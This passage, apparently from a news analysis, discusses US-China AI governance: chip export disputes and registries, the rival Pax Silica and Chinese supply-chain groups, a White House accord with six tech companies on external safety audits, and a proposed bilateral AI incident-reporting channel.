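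Chips have so far been mainly a source of grievance between the United States and China. The American rule on remote access to chips came out hours before Trump left for Asia, and Bessent planned to raise the Nvidia espionage scandal in his meetings. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in May that the two governments discuss chip exports separately, to improve the atmosphere of the AI talks. That may be sensible for a first conversation about safety, but the two topics would have to be joined before either country could show the other its chip registry, because exchanging serial numbers would reveal how Chinese buyers had obtained restricted chips.

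The countries that make chips and those that buy them are also joining different groups. The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* describes Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains with 26 signatories, including Japan and South Korea. China launched a rival organisation in July, whose 37 members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam. Inspectors matching exporters' records with importers' would often need one set from each group. The division is not complete, since Kazakhstan belongs to both groups and Singapore, a Pax Silica signatory, is trying to work with both American and Chinese AI systems.

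The voluntary accord between the White House and six technology companies concerns the companies' own controls. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an external auditor for model safety by the end of 2026, and to aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. None of the published milestones concerns chips, although the signatories include Nvidia, which knows the first buyer of more AI chips than anyone else does.

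The incident channel may still lead both governments to keep better records. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to pass on. He expects each side would need technical staff for this, perhaps at an existing AI safety institute or a new regulator. A government that gave such an office the power to demand incident reports could later extend that power to chips.
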